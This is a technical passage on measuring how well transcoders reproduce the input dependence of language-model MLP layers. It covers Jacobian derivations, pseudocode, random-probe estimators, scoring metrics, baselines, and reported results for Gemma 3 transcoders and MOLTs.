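An active transcoder feature passes on any change in its pre-activation unaltered, and an inactive one passes on nothing. This gives the sum used in the previous section:

$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i u_i^\top$$

The transcoder's Jacobian depends on which features are active, not on how strongly they fire. The biases don't appear in it, but they still have to be correct because they help determine which features are active.

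Skip transcoders, which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed as a way to reduce the output error, add a linear map straight from input to output. Their Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{skip}} = W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i u_i^\top$$

The skip connection's matrix is the same on every token. It could resemble the MLP's average Jacobian and raise the score even if the features depend on the wrong parts of the input, so it makes sense to score the features both with and without it. McDougall and colleagues released versions of their transcoders with and without the skip connection, so anyone using them needs to check which version they have loaded.

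A cross-layer transcoder needs more care. Its prediction for the MLP in layer $\ell$ sums contributions from features in layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers, so differentiating with respect to the input of layer $\ell$ alone misses most of what it depends on. We have to choose an earlier layer $j$, change the stream there, and follow the change through the original model. Let $T_{j \to k}$ be the derivative of the stream at layer $k$ with respect to the stream at layer $j$, for the same token. The two Jacobians to compare are

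$$J^{\ell}\, T_{j \to \ell} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=j}^{\ell}\ \Big(\sum_{i\ \text{active in } k} d_i^{\,k \to \ell}\, u_i^\top\Big)\, T_{j \to k}$$

where $d_i^{\,k \to \ell}$ is what feature $i$ of layer $k$ writes to the output of layer $\ell$, and $J^{\ell}$ is the MLP's Jacobian with respect to the stream. The sum covers features in layers $j$ to $\ell$. To include what the transcoder reads before layer $j$, one has to start earlier.

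Suppose the stream holds two numbers, $a > 0$ and $b = 0$. The first MLP adds $\text{ReLU}(a)$ to $b$, and the second outputs $\text{ReLU}(b)$. A cross-layer transcoder predicts both outputs with a single first-layer feature, $\text{ReLU}(a)$. With respect to the second layer's input, the second MLP's Jacobian is $(0, 1)$ and the transcoder's is zero, so their cosine is undefined. With respect to the first layer's input, the Jacobian of the second MLP's output is $(1, 1)$ and that of the transcoder's prediction is $(1, 0)$, giving a cosine of 0.71. The remaining gap is a real fault in the transcoder, since an earlier source that wrote to $b$ would affect the second MLP's output but not the transcoder's prediction.

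The derivative $T$ must include the MLPs in between. Code for attribution graphs usually leaves them out, because Ameisen and colleagues also block derivatives through MLP outputs so that each edge covers only a direct effect. With that code, $T$ in the example is the identity matrix, the MLP's Jacobian becomes $(0, 1)$, and the cosine falls to 0.

### Features that switch on or off

The derivative treats the set of active features as fixed. This causes little error for a plain ReLU feature, because its activation rises continuously from zero when it switches on. A JumpReLU feature's activation jumps from zero to its threshold. If the threshold is 2, moving the pre-activation from 1.99 to 2.01 raises the activation from 0 to 2.01, although the derivative is 0 before the jump and 1 after it. In a TopK transcoder, a feature can also switch off because another feature's activation rises above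 its own. If both activations are about 3, the output jumps by about three times the difference between their decoder directions. The Jacobian includes neither jump, so a transcoder can match the MLP's Jacobian exactly on a token and still respond very differently from the MLP to a change just large enough to switch a feature on or off.

Automatic differentiation can introduce a different error. JumpReLU has no useful derivative with respect to its threshold, so training code substitutes an artificial one, called a straight-through estimator. Ameisen and colleagues note that their estimator gives nonzero gradients on inactive features. Differentiating through that code could therefore include contributions from inactive features in the Jacobian. Computing the Jacobian as the sum over active features avoids this.

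### The procedure for Gemma 3

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two Jacobians in Gemma 3 models using transcoders from *Gemma Scope 2*. They took 64 sequences of 128 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and dropped the first three positions of each, which left 8,000 tokens. They don't explain why they dropped three, but in another analysis they dropped the first eight because those tokens produced extreme activations, and the reason here is probably the same.

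On each remaining token, they computed $J$ with the gated formula and $J_{\text{TC}}$ with the sum over active features. Because these transcoders predict $y$ while $J$ is the Jacobian of $m$, they divided each decoder direction elementwise by the output gain $g'$, which is $1 + w$ in Gemma. They left out the denominator $\rho'$, which cancels in the cosine, and the small correction for changes in the length of $m$.

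The alternative was to multiply the gain into $W_{\text{down}}$ and compare at $y$. Shabalin and Piotrowski rejected this because many layers have fewer than ten neurons or features whose output lines up with the gain vector and dominates the cosine. To see how strong such an effect can be, suppose the transcoder and the MLP each have 100 outputs, with Jacobian rows of equal length, and their rows are identical for one output and orthogonal for the other 99. The cosine is 0.01. If the gain multiplies the identical row by 30 in both Jacobians, the cosine rises to 0.90. If the rows are instead orthogonal for that output and identical for the other 99, the same gain lowers the cosine from 0.99 to 0.10.

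Dividing by the gain makes the score reflect more of the layer's computation, but it also changes what the score measures, because later layers receive $y$, in which the amplified coordinates are larger. A researcher interested in effects on the rest of the model should compute the score with and without the division and, if the two differ, find the neurons or features responsible.

The following pseudocode covers one token:

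```
x  = input to the MLP, from the original model
p  = W_gate @ x
q  = W_up @ x
s1 = act_derivative(p) * q
s2 = act(p)
J_mlp = W_down @ (s1[:, None] * W_gate + s2[:, None] * W_up)

A = indices of the active transcoder features on x
D = W_dec[:, A] / (1 + w)[:, None]     # Gemma's output gain
J_tc = D @ W_enc[A, :]
# skip transcoder: J_tc += W_skip / (1 + w)[:, None]

if norm(J_mlp) < 1e-6 or A is empty:
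    count the token as discarded
else:
    score = sum(J_mlp * J_tc) / (norm(J_mlp) * norm(J_tc))
```

Here `norm` is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The division by $1 + w$ is unnecessary for models without an output normalisation. `W_gate`, `W_up` and `x` must be the folded versions if the transcoder's makers folded the input gain into the MLP's weights.

The two discard rules are Shabalin and Piotrowski's. Some rule is necessary because a cosine with a zero matrix is undefined. If $J$ is zero, there is no input dependence to match. But if no feature is active, the transcoder predicts a constant where the MLP may well respond to its input, so discarding the token removes a failure from the average. This hardly matters for a transcoder with around 50 active features per token. It could matter for very sparse ones, such as the two open cross-layer transcoders Shabalin and Piotrowski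 examined, which had about seven and nine active features per token at the layers measured. Reporting the number of tokens discarded under each rule would show whether it does.

Restricting `A` to a subset of features gives the Jacobian of that subset. Shabalin and Piotrowski used this to separate neuron features, which closely match a single MLP neuron, from the rest. They also scored each feature by averaging the cosine between $d_i u_i^\top$ and $J$ over the tokens where the feature was active.

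For comparison, they ran the same calculation on the MLP with most of its neurons removed. If $k$ transcoder features are active on a token, the pruned MLP keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute activations. With a mask $\mu$ that is 1 for those neurons and 0 for the others, its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{top-}k} = W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{diag}(\mu \odot s_1)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \text{diag}(\mu \odot s_2)\,W_{\text{up}}\big]$$

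### Cost and Jacobian-vector products

Gemma 3 4B has a stream of 2,560 dimensions, so one Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries, or 26 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Storing the MLP's Jacobians for all 8,000 tokens would take about 210 gigabytes. The pseudocode avoids this by keeping only the score.

With 10,240 neurons, computing the MLP's Jacobian for one token takes about 67 billion multiplications, roughly 850 times as many as running the MLP on that token. Computing the Jacobian of a transcoder with 64 active features takes about 0.4 billion. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, the whole evaluation of one layer would take around 11 seconds, so there is little reason to approximate the Jacobians. During training, however, computing both Jacobians for the 490 million tokens that Shabalin and Piotrowski used to train a TopK transcoder would take more than a week.

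These figures assume the formulas above. General-purpose automatic differentiation typically builds a Jacobian one row at a time, which here means 2,560 backward passes per token. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where they trained one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output so that the Jacobian between their features would be sparse. For ungated MLPs, they derived by hand a formula for the Jacobian that needs only three matrix multiplications. Training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

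Often the response to a single direction $v$ is enough, and the full matrix isn't needed. For a gated MLP, the Jacobian-vector product is

$$Jv = W_{\text{down}}\big[s_1 \odot (W_{\text{gate}}v) + s_2 \odot (W_{\text{up}}v)\big]$$

Once $s_1$ and $s_2$ are known, computing $Jv$ takes three matrix-vector products, the same number as a forward pass through the MLP. For the transcoder, the corresponding product is the sum of $d_i(u_i \cdot v)$ over the active features. If $v$ is an upstream layer's output, converted to the coordinates of $x$, the two results are that layer's first-order effects through the MLP and through the transcoder, and can be compared directly. The reverse product, $J^\top w$, takes one backward pass and shows which inputs affect a chosen output direction $w$.

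Random vectors turn these products into an estimate of the whole comparison. If the coordinates of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Jv - J_{\text{TC}}v \rVert^2 = \lVert J - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

where the right-hand side is the sum of squared differences between the entries. Olah proposed this estimate because computing the full matrices during training would be too expensive. The same vectors also give the parts of the cosine: the average of $(Jv) \cdot (J_{\text{TC}}v)$ estimates the numerator, and the averages of $\lVert Jv \rVert^2$ and $\lVert J_{\text{TC}}v \rVert^2$ estimate the squared norms. One has to average these three quantities over the random vectors before dividing, because the average of the separate cosines is a different number.

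The estimate is noisy if a few directions dominate the Jacobian. For a matrix with 64 equal singular values and the rest zero, the estimate of the squared norm has a standard error of about 18% with one Gaussian vector and about 4% with 16. With only four equal nonzero singular values, the standard error is still about 18% with 16 vectors.

### Mistakes that change the score

Because the Jacobian is square, many coding mistakes don't raise an error. Some libraries store encoder weights with one feature per column and others with one per row, so it is easy to compute $\sum u_i d_i^\top$ instead of $\sum d_i u_i^\top$ by accident. The result has the right shape but usually gives a score near zero. Taking the input from the wrong layer, or applying a gain to only one of the two Jacobians, can also silently lower the score.

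A mistake in the activation function is harder to spot. Shabalin and Piotrowski used several open skip transcoders, one of which came with no stated activation function. It left 99% of the output variance unexplained when treated as a ReLU transcoder, and 15% when treated as a TopK transcoder. A Jacobian computed under the ReLU assumption would have included every feature with a positive pre-activation.

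Two checks catch most of these errors. The first is to reproduce the transcoder's published output error before computing any derivatives, which tests the measuring points, the gains and the activation function. The second is to compare $Jv$ for a few random vectors with the finite difference

$$\frac{f(x + \delta v) - f(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}$$

for a small $\delta$, where $f$ is the layer in question. This tests the derivative formulas and the orientation of the matrices. It needs 32-bit numbers or better, because the 16-bit formats that language models usually run in can round a small change away entirely.

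Falsely high scores are more dangerous, since people are less likely to look for a bug when the result is good. Including the residual connection can produce them, because comparing $h + y$ with $h + \hat{y}$ adds the identity matrix to both Jacobians. In a stream of 2,560 dimensions, two unrelated Jacobians, each with a norm of 20 and no overlap with the identity, would then have a cosine of 0.86 instead of 0.

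Averaging the Jacobians over tokens before comparing them can hide differences between the two layers. Suppose the MLP's Jacobian is $(1, 0)$ on half the tokens and $(0, 1)$ on the other half, while the transcoder's is $(0, 1)$ on the first half and $(1, 0)$ on the second. Both averages are $(0.5, 0.5)$, so their cosine is 1, even though the cosine between the Jacobians is 0 on every token.

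## Scoring the match between the Jacobians

Each token gives two matrices with millions of entries, and a researcher has to reduce them to a few numbers. No single number catches every fault. Below, $J$ is the MLP's Jacobian, $J_{\text{TC}}$ is the transcoder's, and $\langle A, B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. (Formulas and examples without a named source are direct calculations.)

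### Direction and size

Lindsey and colleagues flatten each Jacobian into one long vector, take the cosine of the two vectors, and average over tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the same score Jacobian alignment:

$$c = \frac{\langle J, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle}{\lVert J\rVert_F\,\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F}$$

Doubling every decoder direction doesn't change this score, so a transcoder that responds twice as strongly as the MLP to everything still gets a perfect 1. The relative Frobenius error also catches a wrong size:

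$$E = \frac{\lVert J - J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert J\rVert_F^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F}{\lVert J\rVert_F}$$

A layer that doesn't respond to its input has $r = 0$ and an error of 1. If the two Jacobians are the same size, the error is below 1 only when the cosine is above 0.5. The cosine of about 0.3 for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B would then mean an error of about 1.4, which is worse than assuming that the MLP's output doesn't depend on its input. The error is smallest when $r = c$, where it is $1 - c^2$, or about 0.91 for this layer. Since $E$ mixes direction and size, it makes sense to report $c$ and $r$ with it.

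A few tokens where $J$ is tiny can dominate the average of $E$ over tokens. Summing the numerators and denominators separately over all tokens before dividing avoids this, but it gives the most weight to tokens with large Jacobians.

### One feature at a time

An active feature with encoder $u$ and decoder $d$ contributes the matrix $d u^\top$ to the transcoder's Jacobian. With $\hat u = u/\lVert u\rVert$, the cosine between this matrix and $J$ is

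$$\frac{d^\top J u}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert J\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert J\hat u\rVert}{\lVert J\rVert_F}\,\cos(d,\, J\hat u)$$

The fraction on the right measures how strongly the MLP responds to the direction that the feature reads, and the cosine measures how closely that response aligns with the direction that the feature writes. Reporting them separately shows whether a mismatch comes from the encoder or the decoder.

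These scores are small even for good features. A single product $du^\top$ can score at most $\sigma_1/\lVert J\rVert_F$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $J$, meaning the largest response to any input change of length 1. If $J$ has 64 equal singular values and the rest are zero, that limit is 0.125, though 64 such features together could match $J$ exactly. The transcoder's overall cosine is a weighted sum of the feature scores:

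$$c = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert}{\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F}\,\cos(d_i u_i^\top, J)$$

For 64 equally large features that don't overlap, each weight is 1/8, so an average feature score of 0.04 gives an overall cosine of 0.32. A feature score of 0.04 is far above chance, since a feature with random directions in a stream of 2,560 dimensions typically scores within about 0.0004 of zero.

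Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate the same quantity for individual MLP neurons, using each neuron's gradient on the token as its read direction. The neurons' values are a more useful standard for judging a feature than 0 or 1.

### The share in ignored directions

The cosine falls whenever the transcoder reads the wrong thing, whether or not the MLP ignores it. To isolate dependence on ignored directions, let $P$ be the projection onto the input directions that the MLP ignores on this token, and compute

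$$\frac{\lVert J_{\text{TC}}P\rVert_F^2}{\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2}$$

$P$ comes from the singular value decomposition $J = \sum_i \sigma_i a_i b_i^\top$, where the $b_i$ are perpendicular input directions and the $a_i$ are perpendicular output directions. A unit step along $b_i$ changes the output by $\sigma_i$, so the ignored directions are those with $\sigma_i$ near zero. With smooth activation functions, the singular values have no clear gap between zero and nonzero, so a cutoff is needed. One option is to select the directions with the smallest singular values, whose squares together make up 1% of $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$. The MLP's own share is then 1% by construction.

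The result also needs comparing with chance. If 1,560 of the 2,560 directions count as ignored, an encoder pointing in a random direction has about 61% of its squared length in those directions, so a transcoder with a share of 61% avoids them no better than chance.

A high share doesn't always come from leftover random weights or correlated sources. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can break a computation into very fine pieces, including by feature splitting, where several specific features do the work of one general one. Splitting can create dependence on an ignored input. Suppose the MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(a)$ with $a$ between 0 and 3, and another input $c$, which the MLP ignores, is 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere. A transcoder could use one feature for each case:

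$$\text{ReLU}(a + 3c - 3) + \text{ReLU}(a - 3c)$$

The transcoder makes no errors and has at most one active feature at a time, but on French text its Jacobian is $(1, 3)$ while the MLP's is $(1, 0)$. The cosine is 0.32, the relative error is 9, and 90% of the transcoder's squared Jacobian lies in the direction the MLP ignores. This happens because whether the feature fires depends on $c$, so its activation also varies with $c$ while it is firing.

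Here the MLP ignores $c$ on every token. A real MLP may ignore a direction on some tokens and use it on others. Because a transcoder feature's encoder is fixed, the feature may read that direction even on tokens where the MLP ignores it. To find the directions that the MLP ignores on every token, one can average $J^\top J$ over tokens and keep the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. It is harder to justify a transcoder reading these directions, since the MLP doesn't use them on other tokens either.

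### The rank ceiling

With $k$ active features, $J_{\text{TC}}$ is a sum of $k$ products $d_i u_i^\top$, so its rank is at most $k$. The MLP's Jacobian can have a much higher rank, in which case the cosine can't reach 1.

To find the limit, let $Q$ be the projection onto the span of the active decoders. Everything the transcoder writes lies in that span, so $QJ_{\text{TC}} = J_{\text{TC}}$ and

$$\langle J, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle = \langle QJ, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle \le \lVert QJ\rVert_F\,\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F$$

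A $k$-dimensional span captures the most of $J$ when it contains the output directions with the $k$ largest singular values, so $\lVert QJ\rVert_F^2 \le \sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2$. Dividing by the two norms gives the rank ceiling:

$$c \le \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

A transcoder reaches it if its Jacobian is the first $k$ terms of the singular value decomposition.

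For $J = \text{diag}(3, 2, 1, 0)$, the squared singular values are 9, 4, 1 and 0, so the ceiling with one active feature is $\sqrt{9/14} = 0.80$. In the table, "slope" is the change in output per unit change in each coordinate read.

| What the feature does | Cosine | Relative error | Share in ignored directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 1, writes 1, slope 3 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Reads 1, writes 1, slope 9 | 0.80 | 2.93 | 0 |
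| Reads 1 and 4 equally, writes 1, slope 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Reads 4, writes 1, slope 3 | 0 | 1.64 | 100% |
| Reads 2, writes 1, slope 3 | 0 | 1.64 | 0 |

The last two features have the same cosine and error, and only the ignored share distinguishes them. One depends on something the MLP ignores, and the other on something the MLP uses for a different output.

The ceiling depends on the MLP. If $J$ had 1,000 equal singular values and 50 features were active, no transcoder could score above 0.22. If the singular values instead fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., the ceiling would be 0.99. A cosine of 0.2 would be close to the ceiling in the first case and far below it in the second, so researchers have to measure the ceiling for each layer. They should use each token's count of active features because, when the count varies, the ceiling at the average count is higher than the average ceiling.

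The ceiling is higher than a transcoder can be expected to reach, because the singular value decomposition picks new directions for every token, while a transcoder has to choose from a fixed dictionary of encoders and decoders.

The ceiling also matters when comparing kinds of replacement layer. Lindsey and colleagues propose a layer whose active units are low-rank matrices instead of single encoder–decoder pairs, and note that its Jacobian can have a rank far above its L0. At equal L0, this layer has a higher ceiling than a transcoder, so part of any advantage in cosine may come from rank alone. A skip transcoder has a similar advantage because its linear connection can have full rank.

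Olah doubts that 1 is the right target. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active concept and nine small ones for the rest, which a good transcoder need not copy. If the large value is 3 and the other nine are each 1, a transcoder that captures only the active concept scores $\sqrt{9/18} = 0.71$. This explanation of the small values is a conjecture. They are still part of how the MLP responds to changes in its input, so I wouldn't discard them without evidence that they are noise.

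### Estimating the scores with random probes

The random probe vectors of the previous section work because $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] = I$. For any two matrices of the same shape,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Av)\cdot(Bv)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{tr}(A^\top B\,vv^\top)\big] = \text{tr}(A^\top B) = \langle A, B\rangle$$

Setting $A = B = J - J_{\text{TC}}$ gives the squared error, and setting $A = J$ and $B = J_{\text{TC}}$ gives the inner product.

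Olah leaves the constant in front of the squared-error estimate unspecified because it depends on how one draws $v$. The constant is 1 for the vectors above and $n$, the number of dimensions, for random vectors of length 1, since these have $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] = I/n$. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) derives this constant for image classifiers and includes it in the algorithm, but omits it from the printed formula for averaging over several vectors. Copying that formula for Gemma 3 4B would make the squared-error estimate 2,560 times too small. The constant cancels in $c$ and $E$ if every term uses the same kind of probe, but it matters for anything in absolute units, such as a training penalty.

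We can also probe the Jacobian from the output side, because $\lVert J^\top w\rVert^2$ has the same average as $\lVert Jv\rVert^2$. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prefer this when they use automatic differentiation, since each $J^\top w$ needs only a backward pass through a computation that has already run. They also estimate part of a Jacobian by removing each random vector's component along the input $x$ before multiplying. The same method works for any projection, so the average of $\lVert J_{\text{TC}}Pv\rVert^2$ is $\lVert J_{\text{TC}}P\rVert_F^2$, the numerator of the ignored share.

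The number of probes needed depends on the singular values. Chen, Halikias and colleagues (2026), in *Hutch#*, give the variance of the squared-norm estimate with $N$ Gaussian probes as $\frac{2}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^4$. Relative to the true value, the standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{NR}}, \qquad R = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

where $R$ acts as an effective number of singular values. For the inner product, *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) includes a standard bound on the variance, $2\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2$ for one probe, which holds for Gaussian entries and for entries of ±1. It follows that the error this causes in the cosine has a standard deviation of at most

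$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\lVert J\rVert_F}$$

If the largest singular value holds 10% of the squared total, 16 probes leave an uncertainty of up to 0.11 on one token. Averaging over 8,000 tokens, with fresh probes for each, reduces the uncertainty to about 0.001.

This assumes the norms in the denominator are exact. If they are estimates too, their noise biases each token's cosine, and averaging over tokens doesn't remove the bias. For a single-layer transcoder, most of the calculation can be exact at little cost:

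$$\langle J, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle = \sum_i d_i^\top J u_i, \qquad \lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (d_i\cdot d_j)(u_i\cdot u_j)$$

The sums run over active features. The inner product needs one Jacobian-vector product per active feature, perhaps 50 instead of 2,560, and the transcoder's norm needs only dot products. One can estimate the remaining term, $\lVert J\rVert_F$, with many probes, or compute it once and store it for every transcoder trained on that layer. Random probes are more useful during training and for cross-layer transcoders, where derivatives pass through other layers.

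Chen and colleagues also propose an estimator that combines $N$ input-side and $N$ output-side probes with a correction term. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it beats the plain method with the same total number of probes only when $N > 2(R + 1)$. With an effective rank of 64, that means more than 130 probes on each side, so the plain method is the better choice for most Jacobian comparisons. Their observation that probes chosen in advance can be shared is more useful here. The same set of products $Jv$ can be used to compare the MLP with a transcoder, a subset of the transcoder's features and any number of baselines.

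### Weighting by the data's covariance

So far every input direction has counted equally. One could instead weight directions by how much the data vary along them, replacing $\langle A, B\rangle$ with

$$\langle A, B\rangle_\Sigma = \text{tr}(A\,\Sigma\,B^\top)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This amounts to using probes taken from the data, $v = (x - x')/\sqrt{2}$, with $x$ and $x'$ from two randomly chosen tokens.

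It sounds like an improvement, since it concentrates on changes that really occur, but it can hide misattribution. In the earlier two-source example, where the transcoder reads $u$ instead of its near-copy $w$, the Jacobians are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c_\Sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times 1.01}} = 0.995$$

The unweighted cosine is 0, but the weighted score is almost perfect because $u$ and $w$ nearly always change together, so the mismatch between the Jacobians adds little to the output error.

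Covariance weighting is right for testing whether the transcoder's output will change as the MLP's does when their input moves from one typical value to another, as when a researcher replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. Equal weighting is safer for changes that break the usual correlations, such as adding an arbitrary vector to the residual stream or removing one layer's output.

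Equal weighting has a drawback for attribution, which is that it penalises errors in directions that no upstream layer writes to. A third weighting avoids both problems. The input is a sum of upstream outputs $o_s$, so $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ contains a term $\mathbb{E}[o_s o_t^\top]$ for every pair of sources. The terms that pair different sources are what hid the error above. Dropping them leaves

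$$\Sigma_{\text{src}} = \sum_s \mathbb{E}[o_s o_s^\top]$$

One passes each upstream output $o_s$ separately through both Jacobians and sums the dot products $(Jo_s)\cdot(J_{\text{TC}}o_s)$ over sources and tokens. The sources should be the units that will receive credit, whether whole layers or individual features.

The next table compares the three weightings on the two-source example and on the earlier MLP $\text{ReLU}(2a - b)$, whose transcoder also reads an input $c$ that is always zero in the data. A different source writes each of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

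| Weighting | Cosine, wrong source | Cosine, unused input |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equal | 0 | 0.91 |
| Data covariance | 0.995 | 1 |
| Each source separately | 0 | 1 |

Weighting each source separately gives the right answer about attribution in both cases. This score doesn't detect the dependence on $c$, which would matter on an unusual prompt where $c$ isn't zero, so it should be used alongside the unweighted cosine.

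### Baselines

A cosine of 0.3 is hard to interpret without baselines. The rank ceiling is the highest cosine possible with a given number of features, and two other baselines help explain why a transcoder scores below it.

One baseline is the pruned MLP from the previous section, which has as many neurons as the transcoder has active features. Each neuron contributes one outer product of a write direction and a read direction to the Jacobian, so the pruned MLP's Jacobian has the same maximum rank as the transcoder's. If the pruned MLP scores higher, sparsity alone can't explain the transcoder's low score. The comparison somewhat favours the pruned MLP, though, because the read directions of gated neurons change with the input.

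Shabalin and Piotrowski choose neurons by activation, which weakens the neuron baseline. A neuron with a gate value of 3 and an up value of 0 has no output, so this rule drops it, yet its output changes by about 3 for each unit change in the up value. Ranking neurons by the size of their contribution to the Jacobian, $\lVert w_{\text{down}}\rVert\,\lVert s_1 w_{\text{gate}} + s_2 w_{\text{up}}\rVert$, would usually give a stronger baseline. The activation rule has the advantage of selecting the same neurons one would use to approximate the output.

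The other baseline replaces the MLP's Jacobian with one from a randomly chosen token, while keeping the transcoder's Jacobian from the original token. This measures how much of the score comes from behaviour that is the same on every token. Suppose the MLP's Jacobian is $(1, 1, 0)$ on half the tokens and $(1, 0, 1)$ on the other half. A transcoder whose Jacobian is always $(1, 0, 0)$ scores 0.71 whether the MLP's Jacobian comes from the same token or from one in the other half, so it captures nothing that distinguishes the two halves. A perfect transcoder scores 1 against the same token and 0.5 against a token from the other half.

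Comparing the MLP's own Jacobians on two random tokens shows how much they vary between tokens. If they are nearly the same on every token, even a perfect transcoder would have a high shuffled score, so a small gap between the true and shuffled scores wouldn't be evidence against the transcoder.

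## What the comparison has shown in language models

Two groups have compared Jacobians in trained language models. Lindsey and colleagues did so in 2025 to judge transcoders against a rival replacement layer. They found that transcoders matched the MLP less well and got worse as they grew. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked which transcoder features produce the match, and traced nearly all of it to features that copy single MLP neurons. (Calculations and small examples in this section are direct calculations unless they name a source.)

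### Transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms

The rival layer is a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. A transcoder feature writes along one fixed direction whenever it fires. A MOLT unit multiplies the input by a matrix instead:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\, U_t V_t\, x$$

The vector $e_t$ and the bias $b_t$ determine how active transform $t$ is, and most transforms are off on any given token. $V_t$ compresses the input to a short list of numbers and $U_t$ expands that list into an output, so the matrix $U_tV_t$ has low rank. The sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the Frobenius norm of the transform's matrix, so shrinking the activations while scaling up the matrices doesn't reduce the penalty.

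Lindsey and colleagues designed MOLTs because they think transcoders break computations into too many pieces. For example, their transcoders had done addition with separate features for individual sums such as 6 + 9. For every transform of rank 512, the best MOLTs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. The average rank is about 83, so an average transform has about as many parameters as 83 transcoder features. On that model's middle layer, the smallest MOLTs had a lower output error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

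The Jacobian comparison used the 18-layer model from the earlier circuit-tracing work rather than Haiku. At equal L0, the MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than the transcoders. Larger transcoders also had lower alignment than smaller ones, while the MOLTs' alignment was more stable across sizes. Lindsey and colleagues called the work preliminary and had not yet repeated this comparison on Haiku.

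They attribute the MOLTs' advantage to rank. If $\phi$ is a ReLU, each active transform adds this to the Jacobian:

$$U_t\big[(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,V_t + V_t x\, e_t^\top\big]$$

The first term is the transform acting on the change in the input, and the second is the change in how active the transform is. Both have $U_t$ on the left, so their sum can have rank up to that of $U_t$. Ten active transforms of average rank could give a Jacobian of rank 830, while ten active transcoder features give at most 10. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* that a transcoder with $K$ active features has outputs confined to $K$ dimensions, apart from its bias. Their mixture-of-decoders layer shares parameters between transforms so that each can have full rank. They compared output errors, not Jacobians.

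The MOLTs' higher score may therefore owe more to their higher rank ceiling than to better input dependence. But rank doesn't explain why the transcoders got worse with size, because at a fixed L0 a wide transcoder has the same ceiling as a narrow one. Finer feature splitting seems a more likely cause, since it can make features read inputs that the MLP ignores, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

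### How many features copy a neuron

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski started from this result, which made transcoders look less necessary. If it holds, a transcoder's features might mostly duplicate the MLP's neurons.

To check, they compared every transcoder feature with every neuron. They counted a gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. The read direction is the sum of the neuron's gate and up weights for the positive sign and their difference for the negative. A feature is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the read and write directions, respectively, of the same unit (some analyses use 0.6). The next table shows how common these features are in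 some of the 13 open transcoders they examined. "Early" and "late" mean the first and second halves of the model.

| Model | Share of all features, late | Share of active features, early | Share of active features, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
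| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

The Gemma rows are for the sparser of the two *Gemma Scope 2* variants, and each transcoder has 262,144 features. If each of these transcoders had exactly one feature for each sign of each neuron, the shares in the first column would be 5.3%, 7.8%, 11.7% and 16.4%. The measured shares are close to these values, so they rise with model size mostly because larger models have more neurons.

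Neuron features make up a much larger share of active features than of all features because they fire, on average, more than ten times as often as the others. The table doesn't quite support the paper's summary that they account for over half of late-layer activity. That is true for some of these transcoders, and for more at the looser threshold.

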